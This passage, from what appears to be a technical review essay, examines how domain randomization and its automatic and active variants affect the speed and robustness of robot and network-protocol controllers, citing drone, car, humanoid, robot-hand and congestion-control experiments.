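|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | failed | 6 | 0.6% | failed | 10 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 7.1 | 39 | 0.3% | 8.7 | 46 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 6.5 | 35 | 0.0% | 8.1 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 30% | 6.4 | 37 | 0.0% | 7.0 | 42 | 0.1% |
| General | 6.4 | 31 | 5.4% | 7.8 | 46 | 1.2% |

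The policies trained without randomization earned the highest reward in simulation on both drones and rarely crashed there. On the real drones, they passed between 5 and 13 gates and then missed the rest. A designer who looked only at simulated rewards would have chosen no randomization, the only setting that failed on the real drones.

Among the policies that worked, more randomization generally meant slower flight. As randomization rose from 10% to 30%, average speed fell by 10% on the smaller drone and 19% on the larger one, and top speed fell by 24% and 28%. The number of gates passed fell less, by 4% and 10%. The 5-inch drone passed the most gates at 20%, although it flew faster at 10%. Ferede and colleagues conclude that their reward does not quite match lap time, because it gives no incentive to fly close to the edges of the gates. The fastest real lap took 1.9 seconds, compared with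 a theoretical minimum of 1.07 seconds for the 5-inch drone, so randomization explains only part of the policies' shortfall.

Wide randomization also reduced performance much more in simulation than in reality. The researchers repeated every real flight in the simulator from the same starting conditions. For the 3-inch drone, widening the randomization from 10% to 30% reduced the reward from 78 to 61 in simulation, but only from 60 to 54 in reality. The 5-inch drone lost about 21 points in simulation and 9 in reality. The policies trained with narrow ranges were better tuned to the simulator, and they lost much of that advantage on the real drones.

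The general policy trained on the greatest variety of drones, yet in simulation it earned more reward than the 30% policy on both drones, and it flew the real 5-inch drone faster. Width alone therefore does not explain its results. One possible reason is how the parameters varied together. For the 30% policies, the simulator drew a separate factor for each parameter, including the four that describe how strongly each motor tilts the drone, so one motor could be almost twice as effective as another. For the general policy, the simulator drew one shared value between 200 and 800 for all four motors and then let each differ from it by at most 50. The general policy therefore trained on very different drones, but most were close to symmetrical. Lopsided drones may be harder to fly fast. Ferede and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to be careful about comparing ranges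 by a single percentage.

### Caution, or a failure to learn?

Ferede and colleagues added memory to the general policy, but no version clearly improved the reward. They gave the network either the last one, two or three actions as extra input, or the last few states, which were consecutive or spaced 0.1 seconds apart. In theory, memory should recover much of the performance lost to a wide range, because the range makes a policy cautious when its input doesn't identify the system it is controlling.

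Ferede and colleagues also gave the network the true parameters of the drone it was flying, either exactly or with 10% or 20% noise, and this did not clearly help either. This is more surprising than memory's failure to help, because a network that knows the parameters could in principle fly each drone as well as a specialist. There was room to improve, since the unrandomized specialists earned rewards of 79 and 99 in simulation, while the general policy earned 65 and 77 on the same drones. Much of the general policy's loss therefore probably came from training that failed to find a better policy, rather than from caution required by hidden parameters. They call the result unexpected and suggest that longer training, different training settings or another way of presenting the parameters might change it.

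Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, attribute a similar loss to a lack of memory. They trained policies to drive a 1:8-scale car around a 17-meter track. At the start of each episode, the simulator multiplied parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. For one set of policies, it varied only tire friction. For another, it varied every parameter of the car model, including mass and weight distribution. They measured lap times over 20 laps, and how far and for how long the car left the track.

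More variation in friction tended to produce slower laps and less driving off the track, as one would expect from more cautious driving. Varying every parameter had a similar effect, but overall those policies were slower and left the track more often than policies trained with varied friction alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues argue that a policy without action history or recurrent memory cannot tell which version of the car it is driving, so it has to drive in a way that suits them all. This is plausible, but they did not train a policy with memory to check. Caution also doesn't explain why varying every parameter made the policies worse on both measures, though a harder learning problem might.

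A controller need not lose much performance if the variation in training is small. For their remaining tests, Czechmanowski and colleagues chose a policy trained with only friction randomized, with a standard deviation of 0.02. It averaged 5.77 seconds per lap on the real car, compared with 5.94 seconds for an expert human driver who had placed fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars.

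In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) compared three widths of randomization for policies that do have memory. They trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. The policies include a recurrent network, which summarizes past observations and learns to reconstruct quantities that the robot cannot sense directly. Friction and the masses of the robot's parts varied by up to 20%, 40% or 60% either way, and the delay before a command took effect could reach 5, 10 or 15 milliseconds. Other parameters, such as motor strength, also varied more in the wider settings.

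The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with the narrow ranges, 0.201 m/s with the middle ones and 0.265 m/s with the wide ones. Sideways walking and turning barely changed. The narrow ranges did worst, possibly because the researchers tested the policies in a different simulator from the one used in training, and the narrow ranges may not have covered its physics. The error was about a third larger with the wide ranges than with the middle ones, which Cha and colleagues attribute to conservative behavior. If they are right, memory did not eliminate that conservatism. But the robot may have either walked too slowly or failed to hold a steady pace, and only walking too slowly would be conservative.

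Results in the same work hint that performance depends on how much training takes place in ordinary conditions, as well as on the width of randomization. Its main method replaces most of the randomized parameters with random forces that depend on the robot's state, and leaves half of the simulated robots free of these forces. The resulting policies had a forward-speed error of 0.134 m/s, compared with 0.201 m/s for ordinary domain randomization, and completed 98% of simulated walks under conditions beyond the usual training ranges, compared with 90%. An older random-force method, which also spared half of the robots, had an error of 0.145 m/s but completed only 78% of the walks. Training half of the robots without these forces may have protected ordinary performance, but the methods also differ in the kind of disturbance they use, so the comparison can't isolate this effect.

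### Cases where more randomization helped

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, found that performance under ordinary conditions did not fall steadily as the randomization range widened. It should have if the only effect of widening were to make controllers more cautious. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, such as walking, balancing a pole and spinning an object with a finger, using five range widths. The narrowest had no variation, the next varied mass by 15% either way, and the widest allowed anything from half to 1.8 times the normal mass, with similar steps for friction, damping, motor strength and the length of the robot's parts.

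The researchers tested each policy in 15 worlds with parameters close to normal and 15 shifted worlds, where mass, for instance, differed from normal by 15% to 30%. In the near-normal worlds, training with a little randomization often worked better than training with none, but widening it further could reduce the gain. In the shifted worlds, the two widest settings did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though only those two fully covered the test conditions. On the finger-spinning task, policies trained with 15% variation in mass did well in shifted worlds entirely outside their training range.

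Hamed and colleagues suggest that broader randomization makes the task harder to learn and gives the policy less practice in any one part of the range. They report only the best of several training runs in each setting, which hides part of the performance loss if wide ranges make training fail more often. They also tested every policy in the simulator it was trained in, so policies trained without randomization did not face the kind of mismatch that made Ferede and colleagues' unrandomized drones fail.

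Even modest randomization can help a lot. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained two policies in simulation to balance an upright pendulum on a flying quadrotor. They trained one with fixed parameters and the other with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10% and changed every 10 episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters, the policy trained with randomization earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for the other.

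Haridevan and colleagues say that the randomized policy learned more conservatively, because its average reward during training was 398, compared with 428 for the fixed one. This is weak evidence of caution. The two policies trained under different conditions, so the lower reward may just reflect harder episodes, and the 30-point gap is small next to standard deviations of more than 130. Flying both policies with the nominal parameters would be a fairer comparison, but the paper reports no such test. The experiment is good evidence that randomization improved robustness, but it provides little evidence of how much performance was lost.

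*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence contrary to the drone results. The team built a self-balancing two-wheeled robot that rode down a mountain-bike trail in Zurich without a human operator. In simulation, policies trained with and without domain randomization performed about equally well, and average speeds were slightly lower without it. One possible reason is that randomization can also help a policy learn. The team observed during training that the robot discovered stable forward motion almost immediately when it started each episode with a random velocity, but they did not test whether this explains the difference in speed.

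Jenelten and colleagues nevertheless used randomization to make the robot more careful. For an indoor course with a ramp, a gap and a staircase, they spent several months adjusting the randomization and the course itself, until the policy was cautious enough to avoid failures they had seen on the real robot but bold enough to finish. If the robot turned toward the ramp too fast, it slipped off. If it took the ramp too fast, it flew over the staircase and landed hard on the floor. Taking the ramp too slowly was also unsafe, because the rear wheel hit the front of the stairs, which could burst tires and break the frame. The final policy succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts, compared with 99% in simulation.

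One of the paper's lessons is that "generalization costs speed," but this refers to training on many different trails, not to varying the robot's physics. A policy trained on a copy of a single trail averaged 5.6 m/s in simulation, while the policy trained on many trails averaged 3.3 m/s on the real trail. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of specialization with the difference between simulation and reality.

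In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot called Laikago to walk without randomizing its physical parameters, and the policies worked on the real robot. While trotting, the robot could carry an extra 10 kg and tolerate a delay of 16 milliseconds. Earlier work with the same robot had failed to transfer policies directly from simulation. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to their controller's use of estimated body velocity and fairly soft joint control. Randomization alone was not enough to make up for the lack of either.

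They conclude that randomizing parameters that don't need it can make policies conservative with little gain in robustness, while randomizing the ones that cause problems closes the gap between simulation and reality. But their main robustness test is not designed to detect conservatism, because a policy passed if the robot stayed balanced for more than 10 seconds, even if it ignored the commanded speed.

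A badly chosen range can also make a policy brittle rather than overly conservative. In the Half Cheetah experiment from *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), the policy became robust only when the researchers moved the friction range upward, away from the most slippery surfaces.

### Slower does not always mean weaker

The drone, humanoid, car-racing and pendulum experiments and the 18-task comparison report speed, tracking error, lap time or reward. None reports the policies' gain or bandwidth (how rapid a change they can follow), so it is hard to tell whether the policies responded weakly or just kept a larger margin.

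Rough arithmetic suggests that margin could account for much of the drones' loss. In the earlier invented example, a controller corrects an error without knowing how strongly the correction will work. If that strength varies uniformly by up to 30% either way, the best average gain is 0.97, compared with 1 when there is no uncertainty. This reduction is far too small to explain the drones' 10% to 19% loss of speed, although they had many uncertain parameters and the example has only one.

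Suppose a drone takes every corner at a speed that even the weakest drone in its training range could manage. The highest speed in a corner of fixed radius grows with the square root of the available sideways acceleration, so planning for 70% of normal thrust instead of 90% would reduce cornering speed by about 12%. That is close to the measured loss and requires no reduction in gain, so the policy might still correct a sideways push as firmly as any other.

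The sharper fall in top speed might mean that the drone also accelerates more gently, but a different path could slow it too.

The car-racing experiments come closer to measuring response time, but the relevant test did not vary the width of a range. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator that left out the lag in the car's steering and motor. On the real car, that policy started its steering corrections later than the main policy and spent less time off the track. It averaged 6.79 seconds per lap, compared with 5.77 for the main policy. It was slower because of an error in the simulator, though its driving would look much like that of a cautious policy.

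A direct test would be fairly simple. An experimenter could put policies trained at each width into the same simulated drone, move it 20 cm off course, and record how strongly each policy acts and how long the drone takes to return. Repeating this with a target that moves from side to side at increasing frequencies would show the bandwidth. Ferede and colleagues have published their training code, so the test would not require a new simulator. The distinction between a long margin and a weak response matters more once other systems are involved, because the two affect those systems differently.

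### From machines to counterparts

These experiments suggest that a policy trained against a single fixed counterpart may do very well in simulation and then fail, as the unrandomized drones did. Randomizing the counterpart's behavior beyond some width may reduce ordinary performance, but the loss probably depends on which parameters vary and how they vary together. If a policy trained on a wide range does badly, the designer should check whether longer training or direct access to the counterpart's parameters would help before concluding that caution was necessary.

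The size of the loss is much harder to generalize to other systems' behavior. Most of the physical ranges here extend no more than 60% from the nominal value, but counterparts can vary much more. In the self-play driving simulator of Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, some drivers lost almost nothing by crashing. In theory, the loss from uncertainty grows quickly as the range widens, so losses of 10% or 19% may be a poor guide to losses at such extremes.

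Whether a loss is worth accepting also depends on how much the real system varies. A particular racing drone has one set of parameters, apart from changes such as a draining battery. Training on other values protects against having estimated that set wrongly, but it may make the real drone slower. Real drivers differ from one another, so being a little slow with a typical driver may be worthwhile if the controller will also meet many unusual ones. To judge this, a designer needs to know how the controller performs both with typical drivers and across a realistic mix of drivers.

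A machine's own physics is also easier to identify than other agents' behavior. A drone can detect weak motors from its own motion within moments, while a car may have to start merging to learn how another driver reacts. Even so, memory gave no clear benefit in the drone experiment, so there is little reason to assume it will be enough when the hidden parameters describe someone else's behavior.

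Finally, every machine in these experiments operated alone, so the results don't show whether other systems would exploit a cautious controller or whether its slow responses would cause problems for them.

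## What do automatic and active domain randomization do to the ranges?

Researchers chose most of the ranges in the experiments above by hand. In 2019 two teams automated part of that choice. Automatic domain randomization widens a range as long as the controller performs well enough at its ends. Active domain randomization keeps the range fixed and samples more often from the parts where the controller behaves unusually. Both methods made robots more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. The experiments below didn't compare the speed of controllers trained with and without either method, so they don't show whether either one makes a controller slower. They also varied only physical parameters, so we have to infer what the methods would do to a range of other systems' behavior.

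### Growing a range from a single point

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization to train a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to requested orientations and, in a harder task, solve a Rubik's cube. In earlier work with the hand, the team had spent months tuning the ranges manually.

The new method starts with no randomization. Each parameter has a single value, calibrated on the real hand, so the two ends of its range coincide. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

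1. Pick one parameter and one end of its range at random, and fix the parameter there. Draw the other parameters from their current ranges.
2. Run the controller in these conditions and record its score, which for the hand is the number of goals it reaches in an episode.
3. Once enough scores have accumulated for that end, average them. If the average reaches a high threshold, move the end outward by a small step. If it is at or below a low threshold, move the end inward. Otherwise, leave it where it is.
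4. Clear the scores and start again.

Between these tests, the simulator draws every parameter uniformly from its range. The hand's controller learned from both kinds of run, so it got more practice at the ends of the ranges than uniform sampling alone would have given it.

*DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) used automatic domain randomization on a cheaper four-fingered hand that also turns a cube. The score is the number of target orientations the hand reaches before it drops the cube or gets stuck. Suppose the upper end of the range for the cube's friction is currently 1.2 times the normal value. The simulator runs 256 episodes with friction fixed at 1.2 times normal and averages the scores. The upper end moves up if the average is above 20, moves down if it is below 5, and otherwise stays where it is. At any time, 40% of the simulated hands are running such tests.

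By the end of training, the range for the cube's friction had grown from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.60 times normal. The range for the stiffness of the hand's joints grew only from 0.3–3.0 to 0.3–3.52 times normal.

Akkaya and colleagues summarize the width of all the ranges in a single number, the entropy of the sampling distribution per parameter:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

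Here $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the lower and upper ends of range $i$. Doubling the width of every range adds about 0.69 to the value. The value depends on each parameter's units, so it is mainly useful for comparing ranges over the same parameters. Handa and colleagues note that it is also only a rough guide to difficulty, because a parameter that hardly affects the task counts as much as one that affects it greatly.

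For the block task, Akkaya and colleagues tested each controller 500 times in simulation and 10 times on the real hand, stopping each trial after 50 goals. The simulated tests used conditions from the old hand-tuned ranges.

| Training ranges | Entropy | Average goals, simulation | Average goals, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
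| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The controllers in the table that trained on wider ranges performed better on the real hand, but they also trained for longer. The small, medium and large versions are snapshots of one training run, taken after 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days. Between the first and the last, the typical range became about 2.7 times as wide, and the controller had 13 more days of practice. The XL and XXL versions trained for even longer, with more computing power.

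The fairest comparison is between the hand-tuned version and the large automatic one, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. The automatic version reached about five times as many goals on the real hand. It reached 5% fewer in simulation, where only the hand-tuned version had trained on the test conditions. This small drop is the closest the work comes to measuring a loss of nominal performance. The XL and XXL versions, which trained longer, beat the hand-tuned version in simulation too.

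Growing the ranges gradually also made training easier. Akkaya and colleagues trained new controllers from scratch on the small, medium, large and XL ranges, fixed at full width from the start. All learned more slowly than the controller whose ranges grew, and training took longer when the fixed ranges were wider. Starting narrow may therefore avoid some of the losses that come from a failure to learn.

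Automatic domain randomization has worked on other robots. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) trained a robot arm with a simple gripper to pick up flat objects by first tipping them against a wall. On the real robot, the policy trained with automatic domain randomization succeeded in 78% of attempts, versus 33% for one trained in a single fixed simulation. In *DeXtreme*, a policy trained with the method reached an average of about 25 orientations in a row on the real hand over three days of tests, versus about 12 for a policy with hand-tuned ranges.

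Handa and colleagues also note that the method adjusts each range separately, so the result can depend on which range grows first, and the controller may get better at handling one parameter but worse at handling another. They reduced this problem somewhat by letting the ranges grow independently on each of eight processors.

### Drawing more often from the hard cases

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that a controller learns more from some conditions in a range than from others. The method needs a designer-set range for each parameter and a reference case, usually the simulator's default settings.

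A set of 10 or 15 small sampling policies, which the paper calls particles, moves around inside the range and proposes conditions. The controller runs once in each proposed condition and once in the reference case. A neural network called the discriminator then looks at how the system moved and estimates which of the two cases each run came from. A particle's reward is

$$r = \log D(\tau)$$

where $D(\tau)$ is the probability the discriminator gives that run $\tau$ came from the randomized case. Particles therefore earn more for conditions in which the controller behaves recognizably differently from how it behaves in the reference case. The rule that updates the particles also pushes them away from each other, which keeps them from all settling on the same condition.

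The controller trains only on the proposed conditions, with its ordinary reward. As it learns to handle a difficult condition, its behavior there usually becomes harder to distinguish from its behavior in the reference case. The particles then receive less reward for proposing that condition and move to others.

Mehta and colleagues first tested this on a simulated lunar lander whose main engine varied in strength from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. Weak engines make landing harder, and below about 7.5 it is impossible. Controllers trained only at 13, or on uniform draws from the whole range, failed with weak engines. A controller trained only on engines from 8 to 11, which the researchers chose because they knew these were hard, did well across the whole range. Active domain randomization came close to that result without that prior knowledge. It sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000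 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the controller had mastered them, and then moved to weak ones.

The researchers also tried active domain randomization on two real robot arms, one reaching for a target and one pushing a puck. For each arm, they trained five policies per method and tested each policy on 25 goals at every setting of motor torque or puck friction. Active domain randomization did at least as well as uniform sampling, and its results varied less from policy to policy.

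The method depends on the designer choosing a sensible range. When Mehta and colleagues first ran the lander experiment, the range went down to 6, and the particles concentrated on engines too weak to land with, which produced controllers the paper calls "degenerate." Raising the lower end to 8 fixed the problem. The researchers count it as an advantage that they could see from the particles which part of the range was causing trouble, since uniform sampling would have trained on the impossible cases without revealing them.

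### Wide, but not too wide

Later methods combine a preference for wide ranges with an explicit requirement that the controller still performs well. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) introduces DORAEMON, which solves

$$\max_{p}\ \mathcal{H}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success}) \ge \alpha$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the simulator draws its conditions and $\alpha$ is a success rate chosen by the designer. The distribution spreads toward uniform and stops when the controller can no longer maintain that rate. A lower $\alpha$ sometimes produces a controller that copes better with the full range, because it lets training spread further.

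Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, replace the strict requirement with a trade-off. Their method, GoFlow, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(p) - \beta\, D_{KL}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the average reward of controller $\pi$ over the sampled conditions $\xi$, the second is a bonus for a wider distribution, and the third discourages sudden changes in the distribution. A neural network represents $p$, so $p$ can have almost any shape. For example, the network can learn to allow either of two parameters to be extreme but not both at once, which separate ranges cannot express.

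Curtis and colleagues compared the methods by coverage, the share of 4,096 uniformly drawn conditions in which the controller's reward passed a threshold. GoFlow matched or beat automatic domain randomization, DORAEMON and uniform sampling on every simulated robot they tried. They deliberately chose very wide ranges that included many unsolvable conditions, and a flexible distribution helps most in such ranges.

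The newest of these methods also checks whether a controller has got worse at what it could already do. In *HORIZON*, Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to walk at commanded speeds while seven groups of physical parameters varied, including motor strength, mass and friction. The method proposes a wider range for one group at a time and trains on it for a while. It accepts the new range only if the controller passes two tests:

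- In the new conditions, episodes last at least 85% of their full length, and the error in following commands stays below a limit.
- Back in the conditions of the last accepted version, the controller's reward has dropped by no more than 5% and its error has risen by no more than 5%.

If the controller fails either test, the method restores the last accepted version and tries again with another group of parameters or a smaller step.

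Bai and colleagues found that more randomization was not always better. On their hardest test, which shifted all seven groups beyond realistic values, controllers trained with four groups randomized succeeded in 36.8% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for controllers trained with all seven randomized. They also report 14.7% for a method labeled "ADR," which could stand for either of the 2019 methods, automatic or active domain randomization. They cite Mehta and colleagues for it but describe a method that widens ranges adaptively, so the result is weak evidence about either one.

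All the widening methods test whether a controller can cope with a condition, not whether the condition could occur. *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, a forerunner from 2019, accidentally illustrates the difference. Its method shifts sampling toward conditions in which the controller earns a high reward. For a simulated hopping robot, the researchers deliberately started with ranges that were too wide, including friction coefficients from −3 to 10, although real friction is never negative. The method removed impossible torso sizes but settled on friction from −3 to 3, keeping all the negative values.

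### Do these methods make controllers slower?

None of these works reports a controller's gain or response time, or compares the speed of a controller trained with either 2019 method to that of one trained on narrower ranges. The argument that these methods make controllers sluggish is therefore based on how the methods work and a few indirect observations.

In these experiments, the score that decides whether a range grows hardly depended on time, so a slow controller could score about as well as a fast one. In the Rubik's cube task, an episode ended if the hand took longer than 800 steps, or 64 seconds, to reach its next goal. A practiced controller needed about 4 seconds to flip the cube, and could have taken ten times as long and still earned the same score. Handa and colleagues allowed 80 seconds before they counted a cube as stuck. In Zhou and Held's simulator, an attempt succeeded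 if the gripper was close enough to the target grasp position and angle at the end of a 20-second episode, however quickly it got there.

However, the controller trains on its reward, not on this score, and the reward can favor speed even when the score does not. In *DeXtreme*, the discount factor makes the bonus for reaching a target worth about 6% less for every second of delay. The reward also penalizes fast joint movements and abrupt changes in the commands, so if the hand moved gently, the cause could be these penalties rather than the wide ranges.

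The 4-second figure comes from the only direct measurement of speed. Akkaya and colleagues timed 50 successive flips in each of 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than the later ones. When the researchers erased the controller's memory partway through, the next flip was slow again, and later flips sped up again. The controller evidently used its first few seconds to identify what kind of cube and hand it had.

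Wider ranges may have encouraged the controller to infer the block's properties while handling it, which would reduce the need for caution. After 4.8 seconds, the researchers could tell from the controller's internal state alone whether the block was larger or smaller than average 68% of the time for the small version and 83% for the XL version. But the XL version had also trained for much longer, and the researchers did not time a controller trained on narrow ranges.

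Handa and colleagues report that the policies with hand-tuned ranges sometimes left the cube stuck in one position, while the policies with automatic ranges were able to free it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if wide ranges caused passivity. But the best hand-tuned policy moved slightly more smoothly and naturally. These remarks are informal, and the researchers also slowed the hand after training by adjusting a filter that smooths its commands, so its speed did not depend on training alone.

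*HORIZON* gives the strongest hint that widening a range can make a controller worse in conditions it used to handle well. Bai and colleagues reviewed 1,509 attempts to widen a range. In 414 of them, the controller passed the test in the new conditions but failed the one in the old conditions, where its reward had fallen to 78% of the earlier level on average. Another 656 attempts passed both tests. A rule that tested only the new conditions would therefore have accepted 1,070 wider ranges, and in 39% of those cases the controller would have failed the test in the old conditions.

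This shows that a controller can pass at the edge of a range while getting worse inside it. It does not show that the robots became timid, because the reward combines 14 terms, including speed, posture, smoothness and energy use, and the paper does not report which of them fell.

Active domain randomization could also make a controller cautious by changing how often it faces difficult cases. In the invented merging example, a controller trained mostly on drivers who block learned to wait for everyone. There was no sign of this in the lander experiments, where every method solved the task with engines stronger than 12, but a pass mark can hide a moderate drop in quality.

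The discriminator's reward might also limit the damage or hide it. A car that always waits behaves much the same whether the neighboring driver would have blocked it or let it in, so the discriminator would have trouble telling the two cases apart, and the particles would no longer be rewarded for proposing blockers. But the same thing happens when a controller has mastered a difficult case, so a designer watching the particles could mistake an overcautious controller for a skilled one.

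### Widening a neighbor's aggressiveness

If a designer applied automatic domain randomization to the aggressiveness of neighboring drivers, the range might grow because the controller is getting more timid. None of the experiments above tested this inference, but an invented example shows how it could happen.

A controller has to merge a car into a lane where a new gap passes every 2 seconds. The gaps average 30 meters and follow an exponential distribution, so long ones are rare. The car needs 10 meters. An aggressive driver speeds up during the merge and closes part of the gap, and the controller can't tell in advance which drivers are aggressive. To be safe with every driver in its training range, it has to wait for a gap of at least 10 meters plus the distance the most aggressive driver would close.

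| Most aggressive driver closes | Gap the car waits for | Average wait | Merges that end in a crash | Merges completed within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 m | 3 s | 0% | nearly 100% |
| 20 m | 30 m | 5 s | 0% | 90% |
| 50 m | 60 m | 15 s | 0% | 52% |
| 80 m | 90 m | 40 s | 0% | 23% |

Suppose the score is the share of episodes without a crash. When the range grows a little, the car at first crashes with the most aggressive drivers, then learns to wait for longer gaps. The crashes stop, so the score recovers and the range grows again. The score never stops the range from growing, because the car can avoid crashes by not merging, however aggressive the other drivers are. By the last row, the car waits 40 seconds on average even when every driver around it is ordinary, to guard against a driver who would have to close 80 meters during a single merge.

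The method's sampling could make this worse. If 40% of runs, as in *DeXtreme*, tested the ends of a parameter's range, and aggressiveness were the only parameter, a fifth of all runs would have the most aggressive driver allowed so far.

Two things could slow this process. If the reward penalizes waiting heavily enough, the car may accept an occasional crash with an extreme driver rather than wait for a longer gap. It then fails the test at the end of the range, and the range stops growing. A car with memory could also probe drivers, as in the earlier merging example, instead of treating each one as the worst.

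Changing the score is more reliable. If an episode counts as a success only when the car merges without a crash within 10 seconds, the last column of the table becomes the score. With a high threshold of 80%, the range stops growing once the most aggressive driver closes about 29 meters. The time limit has to be tight, because with a limit of 64 seconds, like the one in the Rubik's cube task, the car would still pass in the third row.

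However, merging in front of an aggressive driver may reasonably take longer, so applying a time limit that suits ordinary traffic at the aggressive end could exclude difficult drivers whom the controller should learn to handle. The designer could instead measure how long the car takes to merge among ordinary drivers and refuse to widen the range if that time goes up. The second test in *HORIZON* is similar, but it compares each controller with the last accepted version. In principle, a controller could pass every time while losing 5% of its performance at each step, which would leave it at 60% of its original performance after ten steps. For a neighbor's aggressiveness, the comparison should be with a fixed standard, such as the merging time of a controller trained only with ordinary drivers.

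The designer cannot tell from either score whether drivers at the end of the range exist. Finding out requires data on real drivers, which the designer could use to set an outer limit on the range regardless of how well the controller scores.

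## What did wide ranges cost when the counterparts were other network senders?

In a 2014 study of internet traffic, preparing a controller for different kinds of senders reduced its performance more than preparing it for a thousand-fold range of link speeds. Some of the controllers became too cautious, but one became too aggressive. The study is older than the two methods in the previous section, and its controllers were tables of rules rather than neural networks. It is still one of the few direct tests of how preparing a controller for varied counterparts affects its performance.

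### Sharing a link without talking

Computers that share a network link each run a congestion-control program, or protocol, that sets how fast they send data. The program isn't given the link's speed or the number of other senders, so it has to infer them from the acknowledgments the receiver returns. If the senders together exceed the link's capacity, packets wait in a queue at the router, which adds queueing delay. Once the queue is full, the router discards packets and the senders have to send them again. In the worst case, the link is busy but carries little useful data, a state that WITest Lab's *TCP congestion control* calls congestion collapse. If the senders send too slowly, capacity goes unused. A conservative sender is one that takes up spare capacity slowly or gives up its share too easily.

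### A computer designs the protocol

Sivaraman, Winstein and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Learnability of Congestion Control*, asked how much a designer needs to know about a network in advance. They used Remy, a program that designs protocols by automated search. Remy takes a set of simulated training networks and looks for the protocol with the highest average score on them. Each connection's score is

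$$\log(\text{throughput}) - \delta\,\log(\text{delay})$$

Throughput is the rate at which data arrives while the sender has something to send. Delay is the average time a packet takes, including travel and queueing, and $\delta$ sets how much delay matters. Remy adds up the scores of all connections. Because the scores use logarithms, halving one sender's throughput is worthwhile if it more than doubles another's.

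Remy averages over a range of simulated networks, as domain randomization does, but it produces a table of rules. The sender tracks four signals: a short-term and a long-term average of the time between acknowledgments, an average of the time between its own packets, and the ratio of the latest round-trip time to the shortest one so far. For each combination of signals, a rule sets how to change the congestion window (the amount of data allowed in transit) and how long to pause between packets. Remy starts with a single rule that covers every situation, improves it by simulation, splits the rule that applies most often, and repeats. Most protocols stopped improving within a CPU-year, or about five days on the team's 80-core machine.

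The researchers compared the results with a hypothetical protocol that has complete information about the network's layout, the speed of every link and when each sender starts and stops. It gives every active sender a fair share immediately and never creates a queue. On a simple network with two senders, Remy's protocol came within 5% of the ideal throughput and 10% of the ideal delay. The team ran all its tests in a second simulator, ns-2, so that a protocol could not succeed by exploiting quirks of the simulator it was designed in.

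### Physical ranges cost little

The team designed four protocols for different ranges of link speed, the narrowest covering 22–44 Mbps (megabits per second) and the widest 1–1,000 Mbps. On links of 22–44 Mbps, the widest-range protocol came within 3% of the narrowest-range one's throughput, but its queueing delay was 46% higher. This increase affects the score less than its size suggests, because the score counts total delay, most of which can be travel time that no protocol can shorten. The widest-range protocol also matched or beat Cubic, the standard protocol on Linux, at every speed, while the narrower-range protocols deteriorated outside their ranges.

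Protocols needed even less variety in round-trip time to avoid depending on one exact value. A protocol designed for exactly 150 milliseconds worked well between 50 and 250 ms but very badly below 50 ms. One designed for 145–155 ms worked about as well from 1 to 300 ms as one designed for 50–250 ms.

The network's layout mattered somewhat more. When a connection had to cross two congested links, a protocol designed for a single congested link achieved 17% less throughput than one designed for the true layout. That loss came from a wrong model rather than a wide range. The simplified protocol still achieved 7.2 times the throughput of Cubic.

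### A crowd made the protocol timid

The number of senders was harder to prepare for. Sivaraman and colleagues designed five protocols for a 15 Mbps link, covering 1 to 2, 1 to 10, 1 to 20, 1 to 50 and 1 to 100 senders. The protocol for 1 to 100 senders came close to the all-knowing benchmark over most of that range. But with only a few senders, it was "unduly conservative" and lost throughput. The paper plots this loss but doesn't give a percentage.

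The protocol for 1 or 2 senders had the opposite problem. With 100 senders, it built long queues if the router had unlimited room for waiting packets. If the room was limited, the router discarded so many packets that the senders transmitted more repeats than new data.

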